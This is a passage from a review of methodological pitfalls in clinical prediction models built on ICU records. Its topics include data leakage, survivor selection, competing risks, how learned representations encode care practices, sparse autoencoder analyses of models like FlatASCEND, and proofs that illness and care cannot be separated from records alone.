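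They also examined 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this. The review doesn't show how much the error inflated each study's results, because most models also have other inputs. Some codes are harmless in principle, such as the code for diabetes, which a doctor usually knows about on the first day. But a developer can get that information from earlier admissions without using the final list.

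Test results can leak information from the future in a similar way. A blood culture may take more than a day to produce a result, but databases often file the result under the time a nurse took the sample. For a model's inputs, Albu and colleagues recommend using the time the result became available. For working out when an illness began, they recommend using the time of the sample.

### Patients who leave before the window closes

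Many models use a fixed observation window, such as the first 24 or 48 hours, so that every patient has the same amount of time on record. Researchers then usually drop patients with shorter stays. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* follows earlier benchmarks by predicting death from the first 48 hours of data and excluding shorter intensive care stays. This removes both early deaths and early discharges. According to *Predictors of mortality and morbidity in critically ill COVID‐19 patients*, which required stays of at least 24 hours, patients who die sooner were probably very sick on arrival or poorly supported beforehand, while those discharged sooner probably never needed intensive care.

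Suppose that 1,000 patients enter intensive care. In the first 48 hours, 60 die and 340 recover and leave. Of the remaining 600, 90 die later. Training a model only on those 600 leaves out 40% of the deaths, even though the death rate is 15% both in that group and among all 1,000 patients. If very low blood pressure on arrival usually kills within a day, the patients in the training data who had it will mainly be those who survived it, and the model may underestimate the danger.

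Whether this matters depends on when the hospital uses the model. A model trained on patients who stayed at least 48 hours is appropriate for use at 48 hours, when staff know who is still in the unit. At six hours, nobody knows who will stay that long. Albu and colleagues therefore advise against including or excluding patients based on anything that happens after the prediction.

A landmark design applies this rule by choosing a time *s*, including only patients who are still there at that time, and using only the data available by then. If *T* is the time of death and *x*(*s*) is the record so far, the model estimates the risk of death in the next *h* hours:

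$$P(T \le s+h \mid \text{still in the unit at } s,\ x(s))$$

*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* uses a landmark of 24 hours on MIMIC-IV. This excluded 13,685 of 65,283 patients, nearly all because they had left the unit or died by then. The model cannot make predictions for those patients, so a hospital that wants earlier predictions would need a model with an earlier landmark.

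Authors do not always acknowledge the selection. *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model* excluded 304 of 1,352 admissions for lasting less than 24 hours and described the rule as independent of the outcome. The rule can't be entirely independent when the outcome is death, because death can end a stay within 24 hours. Longer minimum stays can leave a very unusual group of patients. *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time* required seven days in intensive care and, after other exclusions, kept only 7,871 of the 200,859 stays in the eICU database.

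Researchers can repeat the analysis at several landmarks, such as every morning, and report the model's performance at each. This shows whether a model that works on the first day still works on the tenth. But patients will still differ in how many measurements they have, because sicker patients have more tests even within the same 24 hours.

Landmarks also help with a related error called immortal-time bias. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die in the first two days, and on the third day doctors give a useless drug to half of the 80 survivors. Four patients in each half later die. Overall, 10% of the patients who got the drug died, compared with 40% of those who never got it, because patients had to survive two days to receive it. Comparing only the patients alive on the third day gives 10% in both groups.

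### When death ends the stay

A model that predicts length of stay must account for stays that end in death. According to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, 19 of 33 studies predicted only whether a stay would be prolonged, most often defined as seven days or more. Unless researchers treat deaths separately, a patient who dies on the second day falls into the same category as one who recovers that day.

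Excluding patients who die doesn't solve this. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die on the first day and 40 go home on the second. A hospital planning its beds needs to know that 40% of its patients go home by the end of day two. An analysis that excludes the deaths gives 50%, since 40 of the 80 survivors went home. A standard survival analysis also gives 50% if it treats the dead as patients who dropped out of the study and might still have been discharged.

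Competing-risk models treat death and discharge as alternative ways for a stay to end. If *T* is the time when the stay ends and *D* is how it ends, the model estimates a separate probability for each ending *k*:

$$F_k(t) = P(T \le t,\ D = k)$$

In the example, after two days, 40% of patients have been discharged, 20% have died, and 40% are still in hospital.

A competing-risk model can still go wrong if its inputs contain information about how long the patient stayed. In *Modelling in-hospital length of stay*, Espinosa-Moreno, García-García and colleagues (2025) studied 19,602 admissions to a Basque hospital and modelled the time to either a good discharge or a deterioration, which included death and unplanned intensive care. For deterioration, their best model had a concordance index above 99%, meaning that it almost always gave the higher risk to the patient who deteriorated first.

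That accuracy is suspiciously high for a model based on age, sex and vital signs. Its most important inputs included the highest and last values from the entire stay. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to have an extreme reading, and the last reading may come just before the deterioration. Because the model used data from completed stays, its accuracy is little guide to how well it could have predicted deterioration on the first day.

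Updating the forecast during the stay avoids this problem. *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction* (2020) describes a neural network that predicts every hour how much longer a patient will stay in intensive care, using only the data up to that hour. These predictions improved when the researchers also trained the network to predict death in hospital.

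## What do learned patient representations absorb from the care process?

A neural network compresses a patient's record into a learned representation, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and predicts from that list. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for, so they can encode anything in the record that helps with the training task, including how often staff tested the patient and which drugs they gave. These traces of care are harder to detect than in a simple prediction model, where the analyst chooses the inputs and can at least check them for signs of care.

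### Blanks and clocks

Some networks receive information about testing on purpose. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, found that how often a variable was missing from an intensive care record correlated with death and with the patient's diagnoses. They designed a network called GRU-D to use this. It reads the record step by step, and at each step it receives a missingness indicator for every variable and the time δ since staff last measured it. Where a value is missing, the network fills in a mixture of the last measurement and the average:

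$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\max(0,\;w\delta + b)}$$

The network learns *w* and *b* separately for each variable. If a patient's last lactate was 4.2, the average is 2.0 and γ has fallen to 0.5, the network fills in 3.1. Its memory of the patient also fades in a similar way as the gaps between measurements get longer.

Che and colleagues justify the decay toward the average on the grounds that the body tends to return to its normal state and old measurements lose their relevance. But staff also stop repeating a test when they stop worrying. Training adjusts the decay to improve predictions, whether physiology or staff behavior is responsible. The average also reflects care decisions because it comes only from measured values. For lactate, it describes patients whose doctors were worried enough to test them.

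GRU-D is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. Park and Hong (2026), in *Missingness as Signal*, predicted death in hospital from ten variables recorded in the first 48 hours of intensive care. Heart rate was missing 3.6% of the time and blood pH 89.7%. Their model turns each variable into an image of its fluctuations over time. With every gap filled in, it reached an AUROC of 0.672. Blanking out the parts of the image not based on real measurements raised this to 0.710, and adding a separate image of the gaps raised it to 0.723. GRU-D scored 0.701 on the same patients.

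The first of these gains may come partly from removing made-up values, not only from showing what staff had measured. The second gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. Gaps in the data can also help a model more when it has only ten variables than when it has the full record.

### Orders, drugs and results in one stream

Many newer models have no missingness indicators, because they treat a record much as a language model treats text. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), these models turn diagnosis codes, laboratory values, medication orders and vital signs into one sequence of events, and learn by predicting hidden events or the next one. FlatASCEND, the small model that got the effect of insulin backwards, works this way and represents each event as a single token, such as "creatinine in the middle fifth of results"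 or "norepinephrine".

A patient who never had a lactate test has no lactate token. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a related design, in which 64 patient variables and 25 types of event share one grid and missing measurements stay unrecorded. Omitting missing measurements still reveals who was tested, because the model can use the presence or absence of each token.

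The length of the sequence also carries information. Suppose a ward patient has five vital signs charted every eight hours and ten blood results a day, which makes 25 tokens a day. An intensive care patient with the same vital signs charted hourly, 30 blood results and 12 drug entries a day has 162. Over a whole stay, the number of tokens is roughly the daily rate of measurement and treatment multiplied by the length of stay. Researchers often average the representation over all events before making a prediction. This removes much of the effect of length, but the average still reflects the mix of tokens. In this example, drugs make up 7% of the intensive care patient's tokens and none of the ward patient's.

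The mix of tokens also depends on the database. Sainsbury and colleagues found that diagnoses made up 1.5% of tokens in MIMIC-IV, which covers patients in Boston, and 18.1% in eICU, which covers patients across the United States. Drugs made up 12.7% and 4.8%, respectively. Most of the difference in diagnoses must come from record-keeping, because intensive care patients elsewhere in the country do not have 12 times as many diseases as those in Boston.

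FlatASCEND predicted eICU records worse than random guessing would have. Perplexity measures how many equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next token. FlatASCEND's perplexity was 6.3 on the Boston data and 776 on eICU, while guessing at random from its 220-token vocabulary would have given 220. About half an hour of further training on eICU records lowered its perplexity there to 27.4, which suggests that much of what the model lacked was knowledge of how those hospitals' records look.

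### Why predicting the next event teaches habits

A model that predicts the next event has to predict what clinicians will do, because most events exist only because somebody ordered, gave or measured something. The usual training penalty is log loss, which splits into two parts for a test result:

$$-\log P(\text{high lactate next}) = -\log P(\text{lactate test next}) - \log P(\text{high} \mid \text{lactate test next})$$

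To predict a lactate result, a model has to predict both that staff will order the test and how much lactate is in the patient's blood. Suppose lactate results make up 1% of all events, but half of the events that immediately follow a first dose of norepinephrine at a certain hospital. A model that learns this pattern reduces its penalty by log 50, or 3.9, each time a lactate result follows the dose. Suppose also that results fall into five equally common groups. Without information about the patient, a model gives the correct group a probability of 20%. Learning enough about the circulation to raise this to 80% reduces the penalty by log 4, or 1.4. In this example, learning the protocol reduces the penalty almost three times as much as learning the physiology.

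The two kinds of learning can happen together, though. To predict that a doctor will order a lactate test, a model needs information about what is worrying the doctor, and that depends on how ill the patient is. A good representation for this task is therefore likely to contain both severity and the local response to it, and the task doesn't require the model to separate them.

FlatASCEND learned such habits. In the records it generated from Boston patients' histories, a laboratory result followed a drug within five events 84.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% in the real records. This pattern was not difficult to learn. A much simpler model, which chose each event based only on the previous one, reproduced the general order of drugs, tests and other events at least as well.

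Training a model to predict the next event directly teaches it only to forecast. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasting from simulating or comparing treatments. The review screened 1,455 publications, and only 14 studies in its final collection met its strict definition of a medical world model, which requires a tested model of how a patient's state changes.

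### Taking a representation apart

A single number in a representation usually means little by itself, because a network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. For FlatASCEND, it turns the 384 numbers that represent the record at a given event, *h*, into 3,072, keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those 16:

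$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. Each of the 3,072 entries is called a feature. Because so few can be active at once, a feature tends to stand for something that recurs across patients. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the events that activate it.

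The names researchers give to features are interpretations, since the method uses no medical labels. The features also depend on how they set up the autoencoder. *Glyph* (2026), which applies the technique to images, reports and laboratory data, notes that standard versions tend to split broad concepts into narrow ones.

### Sedation, death and length of stay in FlatASCEND

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, looked for features at ten points in FlatASCEND, from input to output. On the Stanford outpatient records, 45.7% of features at the input responded to a single type of token. At the seventh point, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types.

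One of these deeper features, from the Boston data, responds most strongly to benzodiazepines, but also to opioids and propofol. Doctors combine these drugs to sedate patients on ventilators. The vocabulary does not group the three classes, so the network learned the combination from prescribing patterns. Another feature responds to a high white blood cell count together with antibiotics, fluids and blood pressure drugs, so it mixes a sign of infection with its treatment. The feature most strongly associated with death combines high troponin, a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement.

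The study's examples were chosen partly because they are easy to interpret, so most features are probably messier. The study also did not establish what the sedation feature contributes to the model. The feature may represent sedation itself, or the respiratory failure that put many of these patients on a ventilator.

To find out what the features contain as a whole, the researchers used probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a representation. They averaged each patient's features over all events and used them to predict death, then did the same with the original representation and with a plain count of each type of token. These are the AUROCs:

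| Data and period | Sparse features | Original representation | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

On full records, the sparse features predicted death almost perfectly (0.998) and beat the original representation. At 48 hours, this advantage disappeared, and on MIMIC-IV the features did worse than token counts. Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the full-record result to events near the end of the stay, such as comfort care and the withdrawal of treatment. A simpler explanation may be that the network saw the token that records death, since they mention removing it from the counts but not from the sequences the network processed. If it was still there, one feature that responded to it could produce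 most of the score.

The 48-hour figures may also somewhat overstate performance. In the eICU sample, 266 of 5,000 patients (5.3%) died, the same rate as in the whole dataset, so the researchers apparently kept patients who died within 48 hours. Those patients' shortened records still run up to their deaths.

The original representation still scored 0.880 on eICU, even though FlatASCEND had not been trained on it and a closely related version did worse than chance at predicting the next event in those hospitals. The representation contained more information about who would die than the token counts did, so it can't have consisted only of care habits in Boston.

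The probes for length of stay gave the opposite result. On the Stanford data, the original representation explained 67% of the variation and the sparse features 13%. In the two intensive care datasets, the gap was under 3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that sparse features preserve distinct events, such as a high troponin, but lose gradual quantities. As evidence, they report that keeping 128 features per event instead of 16 made the length-of-stay predictions even worse, and less accurate than guessing the average.

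A problem with the probe explains that evidence more naturally. The autoencoder rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum of the features, so a probe on the features could in principle do nearly anything that a probe on the original list can. Keeping more features should make this easier. The features probably still contained information about length of stay that the probe, with 3,072 inputs, failed to recover. These probes also used complete records, which already reflect how long the patient stayed.

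When the researchers trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting values, only 21% of features at the seventh point appeared in every run. The network was the same each time, so whether the other 79% appeared depended on the autoencoder's starting values. The researchers measured this on the Stanford data, so the chance of finding the Boston sedation feature again is unknown.

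They also tested whether the model uses particular features. They switched off the features that respond to slow blood clotting and checked whether warfarin still affected clotting time in the generated records. In three of four experiments, this changed warfarin's effect more than switching off randomly chosen features did, but the change was always within the range that random features produced. In the experiment with the largest change, switching off random features shifted the effect by 0.055 on average, about as much as warfarin's entire effect in the main study of the model (0.052), so such a noisy test was unlikely to give a clear answer.

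### Recording artefacts in UK Biobank

A feature that responds to asthma will also be more common among people with hay fever, simply because people with asthma often have it. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, devised a way to tell when a feature adds something beyond such ordinary associations. They trained a small network on 5.1 million first diagnoses from 502,383 British volunteers and extracted 7,712 features. For each feature, they calculated how often a given circumstance *b*, such as a second illness or a month of the year, should accompany it if it did nothing but respond to its diagnoses:

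$$Q(b) = \sum_t \pi_t\,B_t(b)$$

Here π is the share of the feature's activity that falls on diagnosis *t*, and *B* is how often the circumstance accompanies that diagnosis across all patients. One feature responds almost entirely to acid reflux. Gastritis or duodenitis was expected to accompany 31.2% of its activity but accompanied 99.6%. The feature therefore represents reflux in people who also have one of these conditions.

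Another feature reflected how diagnoses were recorded. Self-reported diagnoses accounted for 98.6% of its activity, which was concentrated on 1 July, apparently because the database assigns that date when the exact one is unknown. The feature switched off when the researchers moved these diagnoses to 15 June, and switched on in 90.6% of cases when they moved other diagnoses to 1 July. The network had no input showing which diagnoses were self-reported, but the date identified many of them. Someone who saw only the dates might have thought the feature represented a midsummer disease.

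Other features are harder to classify. One responds to asthma diagnoses in April and May, and it often switched on when the researchers moved an asthma diagnosis from another month into April. This pattern could reflect pollen, or it could reflect when asthma gets noticed, since the data contain the date of the first recorded diagnosis and people who visit a doctor about hay fever in spring may have their asthma noticed then. The date edits show what activates the feature but can't distinguish between these explanations.

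Recording habits also influenced a prediction. The researchers used the network's representations to identify people with treatment-resistant depression, which they defined by repeated switches between antidepressants. The AUROC was a modest 0.643, compared with 0.625 for a model based on ordinary summaries of the medical history. Because the autoencoder's reconstruction is a weighted sum, the researchers could rewrite the classifier's score exactly in terms of features. The ten features they selected as most reliable to interpret included anxiety, back pain and obesity, but also diagnoses recorded mainly in primary care and diagnoses dated between 1997 and 2005. These last two features had larger weights than obesity, although the primary care feature appeared in only one of three autoencoder runs.

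This approach worked for self-reports because UK Biobank labels the source of each diagnosis, but hospital records rarely label why someone ordered a test. The data also left out repeat diagnoses and most information on treatment and severity, so we can learn about recording habits from the study but very little about intervention intensity.

### High-risk features in intensive care

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied networks that did receive treatment data. The inputs came from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC and included drugs and ventilator settings as well as test results. Their method ties each feature to a few variables and to particular stretches of time. Of the 479 features that were active in more than 1% of patients, 223 were associated with a higher risk of death and 162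 with a lower one. These are some of their examples:

| Feature | Main variables | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on blood pressure drugs, with high lactate | Capillary refill, lactate, phenylephrine | 6.63 |
| Acute kidney injury with little urine | Urea, creatinine, urine output | 5.09 |
| Ventilation with respiratory failure | Intubation, oxygen saturation, carbon dioxide | 4.85 |
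| Effective ventilation | Inspired oxygen, oxygen saturation, base excess | 0.16 |
| Stable blood pressure | Systolic and diastolic pressure, a heart failure marker | 0.14 |

An odds ratio of 6.63 means that if 10% of patients without the feature died, 42% of those with it did. This association again reflects confounding by indication, since clinicians give phenylephrine, like norepinephrine, to patients whose circulation is failing. The feature also includes two signs of poor circulation, so it represents both the patient's illness and the treatment.

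The two ventilation features are more informative. One marks high risk and the other low risk, so these networks had not simply learned to associate ventilators with high risk. The low-risk feature is active when patients have good oxygen levels while receiving little extra oxygen. Staff choose how much oxygen to give, so even this feature, which appears physiological, partly reflects a treatment decision.

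A language model named the features after receiving their main variables, mortality figures and example patients. Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the names and gave average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Because they had the same information as the language model, their ratings show that the names plausibly describe that information but don't show that the network uses the concepts. Some disagreements were over names such as "cardiogenic shock", where the variables couldn't establish the kind of shock. A feature for severe acidosis also included a type of insulin, perhaps because many of those patients had diabetes.

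These features appear more reproducible than FlatASCEND's. Across complete retrainings, 77% of matched pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. However, the matched features' activations on the same patients correlated at only 0.41. Antal and colleagues found that 53% of their commonly active features recurred in at least two of three runs and 37% in all three. The 37% is the closest equivalent to FlatASCEND's 21%, but each group used its own definition of a match, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the methods.

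### What a readable feature proves

Being able to read treatment from a model's representation doesn't show that the model relies on treatment. A network that predicts death from lactate and blood pressure alone would have no drug data to rely on, but a probe could probably identify from its representation which patients were on norepinephrine, because doctors give the drug to people with abnormal values. According to *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a study of models that interpret heart tracings, a successful probe also doesn't show whether the information sits in a few features or whether those features would reappear in another run.

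Better evidence comes from changing a feature and measuring what happens to the predictions. Yeo and colleagues deleted features in order of importance. Deleting the top 26 changed the predicted risk of death by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for 26 chosen at random from the same selected set. The network's predictions therefore depend on these features as a group, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the blood pressure drug feature or the drug's part in that feature. Antal and colleagues instead added features to the network's internal state. Adding the asthma feature raised the predicted score for asthma even at points in the record where the real diagnosis was something else, so its effect is less selective than its name suggests.

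A feature named after an illness may also be tracking its treatment. Editing the record can help show what the feature tracks. Antal and colleagues deleted earlier gastritis and duodenitis diagnoses from 128 records to test a reflux feature, which stayed active in 68% of them. Only 42 of the records had an earlier diagnosis to delete, so the feature must have switched off in about 41 of those 42. This strongly supports the feature's description, although the 68% figure alone would seem to contradict it.

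The same experiment is harder to interpret with treatments. Suppose a feature called "shock" is active for the invented patient with sepsis, whose blood pressure at noon is 64 on norepinephrine. If an analyst deletes the drug from the record and the feature switches off, the feature may have been tracking the drug. But a feature that tracked shock perfectly might also switch off, because a patient who maintains a pressure of 64 without norepinephrine is less ill than one who needs it. Comparing hospitals doesn't resolve this ambiguity either, because Shahin and colleagues prove that, for the class of models they study, such comparisons cannot identify the biological part of a representation from records alone.

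## Can illness and care be separated using the records alone?

Shahin and colleagues proved that two obvious ways to remove the traces of care from a representation while keeping the illness do not work without further assumptions. One splits the information in a blood test into a part that comes from the result and a part that comes from the decision to order it. The other compares hospitals, on the theory that habits vary between them while biology does not. More data would not help, because several explanations would fit even an unlimited number of records equally well.

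### The quantities and assumptions

The proofs are purely mathematical and use no patient data. These are the quantities in them:

| Quantity | Symbol | In the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology, the full state of the patient's body | *z*\* | No |
| Whether staff did the test | *s* | Yes |
| The laboratory result | *v* | Only if staff did the test |
| The learned representation | *z* | Computed from the record |
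| The hospital | *e* | Yes |
| The outcome, such as death within 30 days | *y* | Yes |

Developers would like to confirm the hypothesis that patients in the same physiological state have the same risk of death at every hospital. Shahin and colleagues call this biological invariance. The name is a little misleading, because a hospital with better treatment would violate the hypothesis even if its patients' bodies worked the same way as everyone else's.

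Testing the hypothesis requires two more assumptions. Exclusion means that once we know a patient's physiology and hospital, neither the representation nor whether staff did the test helps predict the outcome. Representation sufficiency means that patients with the same representation have the same mix of physiological states at every hospital. For example, if a model gives a patient in Boston and a patient in Berlin the same list of numbers, they must be equally likely to have sepsis.

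### Lactate in patients nobody tested

Suppose a hospital has these 1,000 patients:

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, high lactate | 100 | 100 |
| Tested, normal lactate | 20 | 180 |
| Not tested | 30 | 570 |

Nobody knows the lactate levels of the 600 untested patients, and the records are fully consistent with two very different possibilities. Perhaps 10% of those who died and 10% of those who survived had a high level, in which case lactate would not have helped predict who died in this group. Or perhaps nearly all of the 30 who died had a high level and nearly all of the survivors had a normal one, in which case lactate would have predicted these deaths almost perfectly.

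This makes it impossible to say how much of the information about death comes from lactate and how much from the order. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. In this example, knowing whether a patient had the test reduces the uncertainty about death by 0.085 bits. Among tested patients, the result removes another 0.147 bits, and among untested patients, 0.286 bits of uncertainty remain. Knowing everyone's lactate could therefore add anything from

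$$0.4 \times 0.147 = 0.059 \quad \text{to almost} \quad 0.059 + 0.6 \times 0.286 = 0.231$$

bits to what the order already provides. The order's share of the total is somewhere between 27% and 59%, and the records cannot narrow this down. Shahin and colleagues prove the general version of this range. In their own small example, two ways of filling in the untested patients give totals of 0.247 and 0.556 bits.

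The problem predates health records research. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, give the example of a school survey in which obese students are too embarrassed to reveal their weight. If obesity itself affects who answers, no method can recover the true obesity rate from the answers, however many students take part.

An extra assumption can sometimes solve this. In another of Mohan and Pearl's examples, people's willingness to reveal their income depends only on the income, and everyone's work experience is known. Suppose 60% of people overall are experienced, and that among those who revealed their income, 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners are experienced. If *h* is the true share of high earners, then 0.8*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*) = 0.6, so *h* is 50%. The same calculation would work for lactate if the decision to test depended only on the lactate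 level. But doctors don't know the level before they test it, so they respond to signs like confusion and mottled skin, which predict death in their own right.

A more common assumption is that the decision depends only on things in the record. If doctors chose whom to test purely from charted temperature and blood pressure, analysts could estimate an untested patient's lactate from tested patients with the same readings. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) uses an assumption of this kind to examine whether chest X-rays help to detect structural heart disease in patients who already have an electrocardiogram. Only 12,587 of the 98,397 patients had an X-ray. The researchers used inverse probability weighting, which counts patients with an X-ray more heavily if patients like them seldom had one. This reduced the estimated share of information that only X-rays provided from about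 5% to 1.8%.

The correction is not guaranteed to work if doctors ordered X-rays because of something unrecorded, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this from the data. A model that fits the data well is not evidence that its assumptions about missingness are right. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues show that any model in which missingness depends on unseen values has a counterpart that fits the data equally well without that dependence.

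### What the code −1 adds

Analysts could try to avoid the problem by using the recorded result instead of the amount of lactate in the blood. But for an untested patient there is no recorded result. Shahin and colleagues call such a value structurally undefined, to distinguish it from a result that the laboratory produced and somebody then lost. For their four example patients, the −1 code fills the gap like this:

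| Patient | Lactate ordered? | Recorded result | Coded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| B | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | No | Undefined | −1 |
| D | No | Undefined | −1 |

The coded result in the last column always shows whether the test in the second column was ordered. Half of the patients had the test, so the order carries one bit of information, and the coded result contains all of it. This would be true even if staff had chosen whom to test by tossing a coin.

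The coding undermines partial information decomposition, a method that researchers have proposed for separating results from orders. It divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts: what both reveal, what only the first reveals, what only the second reveals, and what they reveal only in combination. (The last part can be large. If patients are in danger only when they have exactly one of two signs, each sign may be useless by itself, while the two together predict perfectly.)

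Applied to the 1,000 patients above, with −1 for everyone untested, the method would give these figures:

- Shared by lactate and the order: 0.085 bits
- Only in lactate: 0.059 bits
- Only in the order: 0 bits
- Only in the combination: 0 bits

The zeros follow from the coding, so they don't show that ordering a lactate test reveals nothing beyond the measured value. Shahin and colleagues prove that every standard version of the method must give these zeros, whatever the patients are like. Even if the measured lactate values had been useless for predicting death, the method would still have assigned lactate and the order 0.085 bits of shared information about death.

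Other ways of handling the missing results also have problems. If analysts include only tested patients, they have no patients without an order for comparison. If they give untested patients a normal lactate value, their choice of value affects how much the column reveals about who had a test ordered. Drawing the missing values at random from tested patients' results removes this information, but it gives patients nobody was worried about the same distribution of lactate levels as patients suspected of having sepsis.

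The code can still be a good input for a forecast, but the analyst cannot read the lactate column as a measure of lactate alone.

### Two hospitals with different patients

Comparing hospitals seems more promising. If biological invariance, exclusion and representation sufficiency all hold, patients with the same representation must die at the same rate everywhere. The death rate at hospital *e* among patients with representation *z* is an average over the physiological states they might be in:

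$$P(\text{death} \mid z, e) = \sum_{z^*} P(\text{death} \mid z^*)\,P(z^* \mid z, e)$$

The first factor is the same at every hospital if biological invariance and exclusion hold, and the second is the same if representation sufficiency holds. A reliable difference in death rates between hospitals therefore means that at least one of these three assumptions is false.

It does not show which one. In Shahin and colleagues' main example, 30% of patients at one hospital have sepsis and 70% at another. A representation reduces each patient to a flag for high risk, which is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die and 20% of the others do. (The death rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the numbers are:

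| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 (216 die) | 630 (504 die) |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 (14 die) | 30 (6 die) |
| All flagged | 340 (230 die, 67.6%) | 660 (510 die, 77.3%) |
| All not flagged | 660 (150 die, 22.7%) | 340 (110 die, 32.4%) |

Flagged patients are 9.6 percentage points more likely to die at hospital B than at hospital A, although sepsis is equally deadly at both. Sepsis is more common at hospital B, so a flag there is more often correct. About 95% of flagged patients at hospital B have sepsis, compared with 79% at hospital A.

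A gap like this appears whenever the hospitals have different proportions of sick patients, the flag is imperfect and the illness affects the outcome. With more than two states of health, gaps could in theory cancel out exactly, but Shahin and colleagues prove that this almost never happens. Real hospitals admit different patients and real representations lose information, so a large enough study should find a difference even when biological invariance is true.

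### The same records with different care

The same numbers are also consistent with a flag that is never wrong. In that case, 34% of patients at hospital A and 66% at hospital B have sepsis, the death rates in the table are the true rates for patients with and without it, and hospital B is worse at keeping its patients alive.

| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, A and B | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% |
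| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Deaths with sepsis, A and B | 80% and 80% | 67.6% and 77.3% |
| Deaths without sepsis, A and B | 20% and 20% | 22.7% and 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from A to B | None | 9.6 points more likely to die |

Both explanations predict exactly the same numbers of deaths and survivors among flagged and unflagged patients at each hospital. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but even a larger sample would not show which explanation is correct. If the cause is different care, about 96 of hospital B's 620 deaths would not have happened at hospital A's death rates, whereas hospital B has done nothing wrong if the cause is different patients.

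The second explanation treats the representation as if it were the patient's whole physiology and attributes every remaining difference between hospitals to care. Adding test orders and results to the data does not rule out this kind of explanation, because the same construction works with the entire record in place of the representation.

The second explanation doesn't need a perfect sepsis flag, which nobody believes exists. Shahin and colleagues can make the flag imperfect there too, by adding to the physiology an independent feature that the flag misses. They prove that the records can't rule out either explanation, but this doesn't make the two equally likely. A doctor who knew how often the flag was wrong could still have good grounds for preferring one.

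Some methods rely on an assumption to separate illness from care. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) assume that the outcome depends only on physiology, in the same way at every hospital. They then train a network to predict outcomes while making it hard for a second network to identify a patient's hospital. A simple classifier identified the hospital 72.1% of the time from an ordinary representation and 39.7% of the time from theirs. Zhang and Li take this drop as confirmation that they have removed the influence of local practice.

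The two-hospital example shows why that does not follow. If the hospitals had different patients but identical care, guessing hospital B for every flagged patient and hospital A for everyone else would be right 66% of the time. The flag helps identify the hospital because it detects sepsis, which is more common at hospital B. Making the hospitals indistinguishable would therefore discard information about the illness. Zhang and Li's network predicted outcomes better at a hospital it had not trained on, so the method may well be useful, but neither result shows that what remains is physiology.

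### When the hospitals agree

Equal death rates do not prove biological invariance. Suppose half of the flagged patients at each hospital have heart failure. At hospital A, 80% of patients with heart failure and 60% of those without it die. At hospital B, 70% of each group die. The overall death rate among flagged patients is 70% at both hospitals, even though the same patient would face a different risk at each. The comparison will miss this difference if the representation doesn't include heart failure.

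Such exact balancing would be an unusual coincidence, so agreement is still some evidence for the three assumptions taken together, especially if it recurs across many hospitals and kinds of test. But two differences that nearly cancel out could also mislead, because a study of ordinary size would miss them.

### How inaccurate would the flag have to be?

Analysts who cannot tell the two explanations apart can still work out what each would require. If the flag is wrong at the same rate ε for patients with and without sepsis, and equally often at both hospitals, the true share of patients with sepsis at hospital *e* is:

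$$q_e = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid e) - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With an error rate of 5%, for example, 32.2% of patients at hospital A and 67.8% at hospital B have sepsis. Among flagged patients, 90.0% at A and 97.6% at B have it. Even if sepsis killed everyone who had it and nobody else died, this difference could create a gap of only about 7.5 percentage points between the hospitals' death rates among flagged patients.

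| Error rate of the flag | Largest gap that different patients could produce |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 16.0 points |

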